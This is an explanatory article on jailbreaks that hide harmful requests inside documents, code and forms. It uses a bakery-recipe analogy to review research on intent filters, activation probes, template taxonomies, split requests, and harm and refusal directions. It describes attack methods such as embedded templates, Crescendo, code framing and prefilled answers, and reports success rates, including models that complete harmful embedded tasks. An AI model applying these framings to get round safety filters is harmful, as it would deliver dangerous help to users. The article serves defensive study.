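# Harmful requests embedded in documents, code and forms: why intent filters miss them and how they are detected

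## Jailbreak templates and the filters meant to stop them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help that its safety training or filters should have blocked. Many jailbreaks look odd because they tell the model to play a character without rules, or because they end in a string of nonsense characters. Others embed the request in an ordinary document, program or form (the host text), and the model produces the harmful content while completing, correcting or summarising that text. The model would have refused the same request in plain words.

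A bakery's website assistant can serve as a harmless example of how the dangerous cases work. Its instructions contain the recipe for the house cake and an order never to reveal it. If a customer asks "What is the recipe of the house cake?", the assistant declines. Another customer pastes in a partly completed kitchen form for the house cake, with the columns for ingredients and weights still blank, and asks the assistant to finish it. This request doesn't mention a recipe, but the finished form would contain one.

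### How a model comes to refuse, and where the filters sit

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using a very large body of text, and this stage does little to make the model refuse requests. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For refusal, these are conversations in which an assistant answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which people or other models score the answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model learns a tendency to refuse from these examples and has to extend it to requests that no example covered.

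Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper primer on jailbreaks from November 2026, gives two reasons why a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests fails. Developers also train the model to follow instructions, so an attacker can exploit the conflict between the two aims, and safety training may not cover every way of framing a request. The second reason probably matters more for requests embedded in documents, code and forms. A developer can collect ten thousand phrasings of a question about a dangerous recipe and still have no example that resembles a blank column in a form.

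Developers therefore add separate safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, describes model-level and system-level mitigations and the known limits of each in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). Filters can sit in three places.

- **Before the model.** An intent filter is a classifier (a program that assigns a label to its input) that decides from the prompt whether the user is asking for something harmful. Some intent filters first restate the underlying request in plain words and then judge the restatement, a step that goes by the name of intent extraction.
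- **On the answer.** A filter here works on what the model has written. An exchange classifier judges the answer, as it is written, together with the prompt.
- **Inside the model.** An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes text.

A guard model is a separate language model that developers have trained or instructed to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and it can serve as either the intent filter or the exchange classifier. In the bakery example, the intent filter receives a form with blank columns. The exchange classifier receives the form and the weights of flour and butter as they are filled in. A probe receives only the model's activations.

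Wang, Liu and Xiao (2024), in *RePD*, sorted defences into those that work on the prompt, those that work on the response and those that fine-tune the model. Their scheme did not include probes. By November 2026, Kumari had reported that OpenAI was developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals while it writes and can interrupt an answer or block a tool call. She also cites Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers, which examine both prompts and answers. In that test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of over 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. These are the company's own figures, and they do not separate out prompts that use host texts. Still, the 86% gives some idea of how poorly safety training alone holds up against prompts that people wrote to defeat it.

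### A template and a request

Most jailbreaks have two parts that an attacker can vary separately. Kim, Na and Choi (2025), in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, write this as

p = T(q)

where q is a request that the model would normally refuse, T is the template that surrounds it and p is the finished prompt. The attack succeeds if the model, given p, produces an answer that serves q. In the bakery, q is "give me the recipe", T is the kitchen form and p is the form as the customer submits it.

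Jailbreaks are easy to produce in bulk because any template T can be combined with any request q. For example, 20 templates and 22 requests make 440 prompts, the size of the embedded-template benchmark that Kim and colleagues built. A filter can learn to recognise T, which works until someone writes a new template, or it can try to recover q, as retrieval-based decomposition and other forms of intent extraction do.

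How hard q is to recover depends on what T does to it. A fixed template is a reusable jailbreak text with one slot where the attacker can paste any request. It can be written as T(q) = a + q + b, where a and b are fixed blocks of text. The request appears word for word in the prompt. Kim and colleagues point out that such prompts are close together in embedding space (a numerical map that places similar texts near each other), so a detector trained on them risks overfitting, learning those few templates and little else.

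With a model-generated template, which Kim and colleagues call dynamic, a language model or an automated search writes new text around the request for each prompt, so wording, framing and syntax can all change. This variety is closer to what real attackers do, but the rewriting can soften or lose the original request. For example, if the customer's form now asks for a list of allergens instead of the recipe, the assistant will fill it in, and a careless evaluator will count that as a successful theft of the recipe.

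An embedded template lies between these. The attacker starts from an existing text and rewrites it in several places, so that the request becomes part of its content while the overall structure stays. Kim and colleagues describe the finished prompt as a draw from a language model's output:

p ~ M(· | T, q)

M is the model that does the rewriting, and the expression means that M produces p when given the template T and the request q. Two runs with the same T and q can yield different prompts, and q need not appear as a sentence in any of them. In the kitchen form, for example, the title names the cake and the column headings name ingredients and weights, but only the two together convey the request.

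In a fragmented request, the attacker splits the request into pieces that each look harmless and make sense only when put together. The pieces may appear in one prompt or across a conversation. Kumari describes a related method, Crescendo, in which a series of harmless-looking questions steers a model towards restricted content. Microsoft, which identified Crescendo, said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

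### Embedding and encoding

Attackers can also disguise the request itself. Wang and colleagues distinguish embedding templates, which place the harmful question inside other text, from encoding templates, which convert it into another format. Their examples of encoding are Base64 (a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols), ciphers and translation into another language.

An embedded prompt differs from an encoded one in that the request stays readable. Every word is ordinary language or code, so a person who reads the whole form carefully can work out what the customer wants. An encoded prompt contains a block of text that looks like gibberish to that person. A filter can act on that block before it knows the content, either by decoding it or by treating it as suspicious in itself. A kitchen form has nothing to decode and nothing odd to flag. Translation is a borderline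 case. Wang and colleagues tested it with languages that included German, French and Chinese, which a filter with multilingual training can read about as well as English.

Their term "embedding template" is also broader than Kim and colleagues' "embedded template", because it includes role-play texts with a single slot and strings of optimised nonsense tokens that an attacker attaches to a plainly worded question. We can learn little from results on such attacks about requests that are built into a form instead of stated plainly.

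### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, whereas in a prompt injection a third party plants instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the user is usually innocent. If the bakery's assistant also sorted incoming post, a supplier's invoice containing an instruction to send back the cake recipe would be a prompt injection, while the customer's kitchen form is a jailbreak.

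People confuse the two because both involve a document with something hidden in it, and the word "embedded" is used for both. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for safety failures, describes indirect prompt injection as malicious instructions "embedded in external content". The two need different defences. A developer can try to defend against the invoice by making the model treat everything in it as data, not instructions. This doesn't work for the kitchen form, because the customer is entitled to give the assistant instructions, and "finish this form" is a harmless one.

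Prompt-injection tests measure how readily a model obeys planted instructions, so their results don't show how it handles a harmful request that a user puts in a form. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in Gray Swan's prompt-injection figures from December 2026, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

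### Counting successes and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that a stated judge counts as having drawn out harmful help, so it depends heavily on the judge. Wang and colleagues first searched for stock refusal phrases, then used GPT-4 to judge whatever remained. Keyword searches are crude. Kim and colleagues used one to spot refusals while generating their prompts, but had people recheck doubtful cases, partly because some templates already contained the keywords. A keyword judge would also record a success if the bakery's assistant filled the form with an invented recipe, even though the assistant had revealed no secret.

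The chance of a successful jailbreak also depends on the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a 5.7% chance that Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against chemical misuse break within one attempt. If fifteen attempts were independent draws at that rate, the chance of at least one break would be 1 − 0.943¹⁵, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how far a one-attempt figure can understate a persistent attacker's chance of success.

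Other testers keep the template fixed and vary the request. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), counts an attack as a universal jailbreak when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In the notation above, that is one T that works for most q. Using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques, FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large is a reason not to assume that an attack or detector developed on one model will transfer, meaning that it will also work on another.

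Detectors also flag some harmless prompts or exchanges. The share they flag is the false alarm rate, which many papers call the "false positive rate". Because attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber caught attacks even when this rate is low. Suppose a bakery assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, ten of which are attacks. A detector that catches nine attacks in ten and has a false alarm rate of 1% will flag nine attackers and about a hundred ordinary customers.

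Most detectors produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system blocks. Changing the threshold can nearly always reduce missed attacks if the developer accepts more false alarms, or the reverse. Anthropic, in its July 2026 account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, calls the zone of harmless requests that it blocks out of caution a "safety margin", and says it made this margin larger than for earlier models. An attack success rate is close to meaningless without a false alarm rate, since a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) covers both in its index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

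For host texts, the choice of harmless examples matters just as much. Wang and colleagues measured false alarms on 200 benign questions written by ChatGPT. A detector that flagged every form with blank columns could do very well on a test made of questions, but the bakery's staff, who fill in forms all day, would get so many false alarms that they would turn it off.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

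Developers and outside testers have lacked an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave and his colleagues complain that laboratories listen to reports but dispute their severity and alone decide the timetable for repairs. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers, so he has both direct experience and an interest in the matter.

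In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores four factors from zero to three:

- capability gain, or what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond existing tools;
- capability scope, or how many kinds of task it works for;
- ease of deployment, or how little skill and steering it needs;
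- ease of discovery, or how easily someone else could find it.

The factors feed into a severity score and a likelihood score, which combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Its baseline moves as other tools improve. Anthropic's earlier draft of a similar scale illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak today would rate zero on capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw.

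The framework covers only cyberattacks, so an embedded request for help with a chemical weapon falls outside it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. The deployment factor is hard to score for embedded templates. Anyone can paste a request into a fixed template, while an embedded template must be rewritten for every request. That looks like skilled work, which would support a low score, but a language model can do the rewriting, as it did for Kim and colleagues, with not much more effort per request than pasting.

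## How documents, code and forms carry a request

The customer with the kitchen form hid a request for the recipe behind the task of filling in blanks. Other tasks, such as continuing a document or correcting code, can also hide a request.

Safety training may include few examples of such tasks. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, read 500 samples from a large public safety-training dataset and found nothing that resembled a translation task. There is also some evidence that the layout of an input can work as an instruction. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, tested four models in August and September 2025 and found that they often responded with something like an implementation when nobody had explicitly asked for one. This evidence is tentative because it comes from a single independent researcher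 and a small sample of models.

### Documents

A customer can make a request through a document by asking the assistant to summarise, translate, polish or continue it. These tasks all look routine, but the risk depends largely on where the sensitive material comes from. Translating a cake recipe the customer already has into French reveals no secret. But if the customer pastes half a page from the baker's notebook and asks the assistant to continue it, the assistant may supply the other half from its own instructions.

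Chu and colleagues' main experiment covers both situations. They paired each of 1,357 harmful passages, in ten categories such as hate, violence and self-harm, with each of nine harmless tasks, and gave every pair to nine models. OpenAI's moderation classifier labelled the answers as harmful or harmless.

| Task | Where the content mainly comes from | Harmful answers (average of nine models) |
|---|---|---|
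| Translation | the user's text | 51.2% |
| Summarisation | the user's text | 40.0% |
| Polishing | the user's text | 31.9% |
| Explanation | both | 35.2% |
| Story writing | both | 32.5% |
| Extension | both | 26.8% |
| Dissemination | the model | 14.5% |
| Style writing | the model | 9.5% |
| Topic writing | the model | 7.1% |

The 51% figure for translation is the least relevant to jailbreaks that draw knowledge out of a model. Chu and colleagues also scored how closely each harmful answer followed the user's text, on a scale from 1 to 5, and translations averaged 4.9. The models were mostly passing on what the user already had. That can still do harm, since translated propaganda reaches new readers, but this differs from the harm of supplying a missing recipe. Extension is closer to the notebook page, but even there the answers scored 4.8, so the models added little harmful material of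 their own.

Some models depart from the averages. In style writing, where a model has to rely mostly on its own knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers 41% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 5%. Newer models were not reliably safer. Across all tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 35.5%, compared with 21.7% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo and 4.3% for Llama 3.

A smaller experiment in the same paper supports the idea that models are less careful with text that a user supplies. The task was to use one of 94 hateful passages to write posts about a fictional character. In one version the model could use only the passage, and in the other it could also use knowledge from its training. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 32 percentage points higher in the first version, and three other models also had higher rates in that version. The two Llama models produced nothing harmful in either version.

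I would not rely heavily on the exact percentages. The moderation classifier matched human labels only about 80% of the time, and it detects harmful text, which isn't the same as measuring whether an answer helped anyone do harm. The category with the most harmful answers was graphic violence, and people have many legitimate reasons to translate or summarise descriptions of violence.

An instruction to treat supplied text as data helps no more with the notebook page than with the kitchen form, because the customer directly asks the model to continue the text. One version of this instruction in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) also tells the model to decline or stay general if the transformation itself would enable harm. To do this, the model has to consider what the finished text would contain.

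### Code

A program can carry a request when the assistant is asked to complete or review it. Suppose a customer pastes a short program that scales the house cake to the number of guests, with an empty ingredient table, and asks the assistant to finish it. The working program would contain the recipe. The customer could also fill the table with guesses and ask the assistant to find the mistakes. If the assistant corrects every weight, the customer has the recipe without asking for any ingredient.

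A program can also contain words that don't affect what it does. *Think Before You Code* (2026) lists variable and function names, strings and comments among the places where harmful content can appear. In the bakery's program, the name of the cake might appear only in a comment and the word "grams" only in a variable name. Someone who checks only what the program computes will see multiplication and miss both words.

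Refusals are also harder to recognise here. *Think Before You Code* describes a scheme for checking separately whether the code contains the harmful content and whether the model warns about it. A model can do both, for example by completing the ingredient table and adding a comment that the recipe is confidential. A judge that searches for warnings would record this as a refusal, even though the customer has the recipe. An answer with neither harmful code nor a warning usually means that the model failed at the task, so it isn't evidence of caution.

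In *SpecCloak*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that five small open-weight models refused harmful coding tasks far less often when the tasks were written as engineering specifications, even with the telltale words left in. The models' internal activations also shifted. However, the rewording changed several things at once, so the specification format alone may not explain the drop in refusals.

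### Forms

A form limits how the assistant can answer. In ordinary prose, the bakery's assistant can write that it won't give the recipe, but a cell for grams of butter takes a number. The assistant can leave the cell empty, abandon the form or enter a weight.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how strongly this restriction affects models, using harmless data. It gave thirteen models inputs that lacked the answer to a question. One input was a social-media post that showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, and the question was how people had reacted. Only the answer format changed between conditions. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when asked for prose and in all 40 when it had to complete a required field. Ten of the thirteen models invented an answer in every trial with required fields.

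The type of field made a large difference. In a second test, on customer-support tickets whose calls nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer from a closed list in all 20 trials, but in the same trials it wrote that no quotation was available when the field accepted free text. When Usman added "insufficient evidence" as a permitted entry, GPT-5.5 stopped inventing answers altogether, while the nine open-weight models still did so in 60% to 100% of trials.

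Claude Haiku 4.5, however, refused to complete the required fields about the post in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. Usman attributes such differences between models to training, since model size did not predict them.

These results could plausibly extend to harmful requests, but his paper doesn't test this. His models lacked the information, whereas the bakery's assistant has the recipe and a reason to withhold it. "I don't know" and "I won't tell you" are different behaviours, and developers may train them separately. The main reason to expect some carry-over is that a required field makes both equally hard to express. Allowing an entry such as "withheld" might help when the bakery designs the form, but a customer who writes the form will leave that option out.

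If a required field leads a model to make up a crowd's mood, it can presumably also lead the model to make up an ingredient quantity, such as a weight of butter. Filled-in forms may therefore often contain invented recipes that a keyword judge mistakes for leaks.

Unusual layouts have been used against safety training since at least 2024, when *StructuralSleight* (Li, Xing and colleagues) had models fill in blanks in trees, tables and other structures. The structure alone succeeded against GPT-4o in 34% of cases. Also obscuring the request or placing it among other tasks raised the success rate to 98%.

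### Task, spread and surrounding text

Documents, programs and forms usually change several things about a request together, which makes it hard to tell what defeats a refusal. It helps to keep three variables apart:

- the apparent task, meaning what the user openly asks the model to do;
- the spread of the request, meaning how many separate places a reader must combine to recover it;
- the amount of surrounding text that has nothing to do with the request.

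The bakery's customer can vary the amount of surrounding text independently of how far the request is spread out. The plain question "What is the recipe of the house cake?" in the middle of a forty-page catalogue is surrounded by text but sits in one place. A two-line form with the cake's name in the title and "grams" over an empty column splits the request between two places, with almost no surrounding text. Some defence researchers already make part of this distinction. *Membrane* (2026) lists wrapping a request in a harmless task, such as summarising or editing, separately from splitting it into pieces and from encoding it.

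Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, come closest to separating the effect of splitting up a request from the effect of the surrounding text. They gave 100 harmful requests to 15 models, either whole or in pieces, always with the same neutral closing question so that the apparent task did not change. They then placed the material at random points in old books of up to 64,000 tokens (the word pieces a model reads).

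All the answers were safe when the request was whole and had no other text around it. Placing the whole request inside 64,000 tokens of irrelevant text lowered the share of safe answers to 95%. Splitting the request into two pieces without adding text lowered the share to 60%, and placing the two pieces inside 64,000 tokens lowered it to 45%. On average, then, splitting the request once reduced safe answers much more than adding irrelevant text did, and the added text had a larger effect when the request was split. Without other text, splitting the request into three or four pieces lowered the share slightly further, to 54% and 52%.

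GPT-oss-20b, one of the models Fu and colleagues tested, could generally combine the pieces of a split request. When harmless requests were split in the same way as harmful ones, it put them together correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. Yet its rate of safe answers to harmful requests in two pieces fell from 91% to 53% as the surrounding text grew. A failure to understand what the pieces add up to may therefore not explain the unsafe answers, although the test doesn't show what the model did with each harmful request.

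The true loss of safety may be larger than these figures, because the judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it got the highest of five harm grades. "Safe" answers therefore include partial help and muddled answers, and splitting a request can itself make answers worse. The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. As the text grew, Gemini 3 Flash's share of safe answers fell from 100% to 55% on whole requests, while Qwen3-Next's rose from 57% to 69% on requests split in two.

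Chu and colleagues found that surrounding text had a larger effect. They built inputs from ten passages of about 100 tokens each, asked six older models to translate them, and varied how many passages were harmful. As the share of harmful passages fell from 100% to 10%, the rate of harmful answers rose by 29 to 49 percentage points in four of the models. Because the total length stayed the same, inputs with more harmless text also had less harmful text, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Length alone seems to matter less. Most models behaved much as before when the researchers lengthened an input by repeating the same harmful passage.

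A difference in the apparent tasks may explain why these findings seem inconsistent with the small effect Fu and colleagues found for whole requests. Their closing question directed the model to the inserted material, and the rest of the text was irrelevant to the task. A translator has to work through the whole text, so one harmful passage in ten is a small part of the task. This is my interpretation, and it would need a direct test because the models also differed.

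The best evidence that the apparent task matters is the table above, in which the same passages led to harmful answers 51% of the time under one task and 7% under another. The comparison is imperfect because a faithful translation has to repeat the passage, while a new post on the same topic does not. Chu and colleagues also tested a smaller change, keeping the translation task and the hateful passages but telling the model to check the text for safety first. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell by 72 percentage points to 28%, and the other five models in the test ended below 5%. Those models could evidently recognise the content when told to look for it.

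### The Embedded Jailbreak Template study

The study that named embedded templates is less informative about ordinary documents than its title suggests. In November 2025, Kim and colleagues measured whether the requests were still present in their 440 prompts, how varied the prompts were and how GPT-4o responded to them.

The researchers tested whether the requests survived by showing GPT-4o each prompt with the list of all 22 requests and asking it to choose the best match. It chose correctly in 381 of 440 cases (86.59%), compared with the 4.5% expected from guessing, so most of the prompts still carried a recognisable request. A filter has a harder task because it doesn't get a list that contains the right answer. Every request on the list was also harmful, so the test didn't measure whether GPT-4o could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. GPT-4o had also written the prompts, which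 may have made them easier for it to read.

To measure variety, Kim and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space, and calculated how much the directions varied among prompts from the same template. This cosine variance averaged 0.00548 across embedded templates, nearly six times the average of 0.00096 across fixed ones. Embedded templates also produced more variety on three other measures.

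Some of that gap follows from how the prompts are built. In a fixed template only the slot changes, so the embeddings can hardly differ from one prompt to the next, particularly if the template is long. Rewriting several places is bound to change them more. The two sets also started from different base templates, so differences in length or style could account for part of the gap. The comparison would have been cleaner if Kim and colleagues had made both a fixed and an embedded version of each template.

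The result on attack success is the weakest of the three. GPT-4o answered the prompts and then graded its own answers from 1 (full refusal) to 4 (full compliance). Answers to the embedded templates averaged 2.40, compared with 2.29 for 1,500 model-generated prompts from WildJailbreak, an existing collection. Kim and colleagues call this average an attack success rate, but it is a mean grade and doesn't measure the share of attacks that succeeded. A mean of 2.5 could come from an even split between full refusals and full compliance, or from an even split between partial refusals and partial compliance, in which case no answer complied fully.

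This matters for their conclusion, because WildJailbreak had the larger share of answers with grade 4, so counting only full compliance would reverse the ranking of the two sets. Kim and colleagues suggest that many WildJailbreak requests were too vague to express the harmful intent. That may be true, but they didn't repeat the grading without the vague requests. The requests also differed in subject. The embedded set had two from each of eleven categories of harm, while WildJailbreak had few on adult content or child exploitation, where models tend to refuse most firmly. The gap is only 0.11 and has no margin of error, so I don't think the comparison shows that either kind of prompt works better.

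The host texts are another problem in applying the study to kitchen forms. Kim and colleagues took their 20 templates from jailbreaks on Reddit and from two jailbreak collections. Such texts can by themselves push a model to comply, and they can also look suspicious. An ordinary form does neither, so results from these templates could overstate or understate what happens with forms.

Kim and colleagues did not compare the success of embedded and fixed templates, so their study doesn't show whether embedding a request in a text helps an attacker. They also did not run a filter on any of the 440 prompts, so their warning about detectors trained on fixed templates remains untested.

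## What embedding changes inside the model

When the bakery's assistant fills in the kitchen form instead of declining, the cause may be failed recognition or failed refusal. In failed recognition, nothing in the model's internal state distinguishes the form from ordinary paperwork, so the model's refusal training never takes effect. In failed refusal, the internal state does mark the form as a request for the secret recipe, but the model completes it anyway. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) makes the same distinction between harmfulness recognition and refusal execution, which is the decision to withhold an answer after recognising the harm.

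The finished form looks the same whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and failed to refuse, so experiments on outputs can only hint at the cause. The results on split requests and on translation with a safety check weakly suggest a failure to refuse. But a model that detects harm when told to look for it may not detect it when its task is to translate a page or fill in a column.

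Defenders need to know which explanation is correct. If the model's activations contain a signal of harm, a probe could detect it, or further training could make the model more likely to refuse when the signal is present. Without that signal, neither approach can work until the request is made explicit some other way.

In this literature, a model "recognises" harm if its activations differ measurably between harmful and harmless requests. The word doesn't imply that the model is aware of anything.

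### Activations and directions

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, with several thousand entries in the models discussed here. Each layer updates the list from the layer below and brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for the last token can reflect the whole prompt. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

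To find out whether harmfulness has a place in this space, they run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They record the activations at the same layer and the same kind of token each time, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (m₁ − m₀) / |m₁ − m₀|

Here m₁ is the average for the harmful prompts, m₀ is the average for the harmless ones, and the bars stand for length, so v always has length 1. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method, called difference-of-means, to 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.

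Suppose that each prompt produces two numbers instead of several thousand. Two plain requests for the cake recipe produce the points (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6). Two questions about opening hours produce (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

A new prompt's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching entry of v. The average recipe request scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8 and the average question about opening hours scores 2.8, so the halfway mark is 5.3. If the kitchen form produces the point (3, 3), it scores 4.2, which is on the harmless side, and this would be failed recognition. If the form scored 7.5 and the assistant still filled in the weights, that would be failed refusal.

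A direction captures whatever differs on average between the two sets, which can include length, topic and style as well as harm. Chua and colleagues took their harmful prompts from a safety benchmark and their harmless ones from a collection of general conversations, so the sets probably differ somewhat in style. A direction can also be easy to measure without affecting what the model does. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes.

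A probe instead finds a direction by learning from labelled examples which weights best separate the two classes. *NeuroBreak* (2025) tested probes on prompts from a safety benchmark with attacks added. Their accuracy was 76% in the early layers and up to 93% in later ones, so probes can often detect harm in the later layers even when a prompt contains an attack. However, the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, so the 93% doesn't measure how well such a probe would work on an unfamiliar kind of host text.

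### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Researchers had previously treated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts as a single signal that led to refusal.

They compared two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last of the few special tokens that chat software adds after it to mark where the message ends and the answer should begin. At both positions, the model has already processed the whole request. Without the special tokens, Llama 3 refused 59% of plain harmful requests instead of 96%, and the other two models also refused less often.

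Harm and refusal ordinarily go together, so the main test relied on the models' mistakes. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless ones that they had refused. At the last token of the request, activations for the answered harmful requests lay closer to those for other harmful requests, and activations for the refused harmless requests lay closer to those for other harmless ones. At the last marker, the activations grouped instead by whether the model refused.

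This gave a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Steering along either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the best settings produced refusals in 94% of cases with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama 2 and Qwen2. The fact that both directions can cause refusals would, alone, be consistent with them measuring the same thing.

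To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction produced "No", while steering against the refusal direction did not change the answer. This is the best evidence that the harmfulness direction is related to harm, because steering along it changed the model's answer to a question about harm.

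Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals in three kinds of successful jailbreak. Fixed templates and strings of optimised nonsense tokens generally lowered the refusal signal, and in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made a harmful request register as harmless, so neither explanation covers every attack. This difference matters for the kitchen form, because an embedded template works more like rewriting the request than pasting it into a slot.

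They also found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of harm, whereas the refusal directions for different categories are similar. A harmfulness direction averaged over many categories may therefore be poor at detecting a kind of harm that was rare among the examples. For instance, a direction based on requests about weapons may not respond at all to a request for a confidential recipe.

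### Three patterns of suppression

In HARC, which appeared a year later, Chua and colleagues applied the same two directions to three published attacks, one of which resembles an ordinary host text. One attack has the model take on a persona without rules, another uses a language model to reword the request repeatedly, and the last turns the request into a code-completion task. On Llama 3.1 8B, successful attacks produced three different patterns at the end of the prompt.

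| Type of attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | stays high | low | strong |
| Semantic rewriting | lower than for harmless prompts | present | strong |
| Code framing | near the level of harmless prompts | near the level of harmless prompts | moderate |

With persona framing, the failure is in refusal. The model's activations for the code attack lie close to those for harmless prompts, which suggests that the model fails to recognize the request as harmful, at least until it begins to answer. In the bakery example, the cake-scaling program with an empty ingredient table would register as just another program.

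"Suppression" may be the wrong word for the code attack, because it implies that a signal existed and the attack weakened it. The measurements are equally consistent with a signal that never formed, because nothing in the code resembled the plain requests from which Chua and colleagues calculated their directions.

The rewriting attack is harder to explain because its prompts had a refusal signal, yet the model answered them. This fits poorly with the paper's broader claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. The refusal direction may capture only part of what decides whether a model refuses, or the rewritten prompts may score highly on it because of their style. Chua and colleagues similarly suggest that the harmfulness signal was unusually low because the rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded text.

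The patterns are also less distinct on Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model examined closely. The persona and rewriting attacks both had moderate to high scores on both directions, and the persona attack was the closer of the two to plain harmful requests. Only the code attack gave the same result on both models, with its prompts overlapping harmless ones. This finding is the most directly relevant to host texts, but it rests on only one attack.

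The results could also depend on which layer is measured. On Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide around layer 12, where they would look like one signal, and separate in later layers. The patterns in the table come from layer 27, where the separation is clear. Chua and colleagues also checked the other layers and found that the code attack's harmfulness signal stayed near zero throughout the network, so the result for that attack doesn't depend on the choice of layer.

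The code attack looks harmless inside the model, but it succeeded less often than the rewriting attack. Against the unmodified Llama model, the code attack succeeded in 35% of cases and the rewriting attack in 47%. On Qwen, the rates were 42% and 75%. One possible reason is that a small model often fails at the coding task and produces nothing harmful. The code attack succeeded in 69% of cases on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. If this explanation is right, tests on small models understate the danger of requests in code and forms, because larger models are better at completing them.

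### Signals during the answer

Once the assistant fills the rows of the kitchen form with flour, butter and their weights, the text contains the recipe, even if the blank form looked harmless. Chua and colleagues looked for a corresponding change inside the models, using new directions calculated from the first 32 tokens of answers. The response-side harmfulness direction runs from harmless answers to harmful ones, and the refusal direction runs from harmful answers to refusals of the same requests.

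Answers to the persona and rewriting attacks then looked much like harmful answers to plain requests, with strong signals on both directions. Answers to the code attack moved away from the harmless group but reached only a moderate level. So the model can recognize harm in its answer after missing it in the prompt, though it did so least for the code attack, which resembles an ordinary host text. One likely reason is that answers to the code attack are code, while the harmful answers used to derive the directions were mostly ordinary prose.

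The return of recognition is well supported for persona framing and rewriting, but only weakly for the code attack. Chua and colleagues plotted each attack at the token where its signals peaked, which favours finding a signal. Their paper is also inconsistent, since the analysis describes a moderate signal for the code attack, while the limitations section gives it as an example of an attack that the models treat as fully benign in both prompt and answer. In Llama's late layers, the refusal signal during answers to the code attack was negative.

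Chua and colleagues suggest that a strong signal of harm halfway through an answer doesn't stop the model because it comes after the prompt has committed the model to complying. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that when an attacker supplied the opening words of the answer, refusal collapsed in small models even though harm stayed readable inside them. A comparison with a model without safety training suggested that the cause was the general tendency of language models to continue a text. A half-finished form invites continuation in much the same way, although none of these studies tested one.

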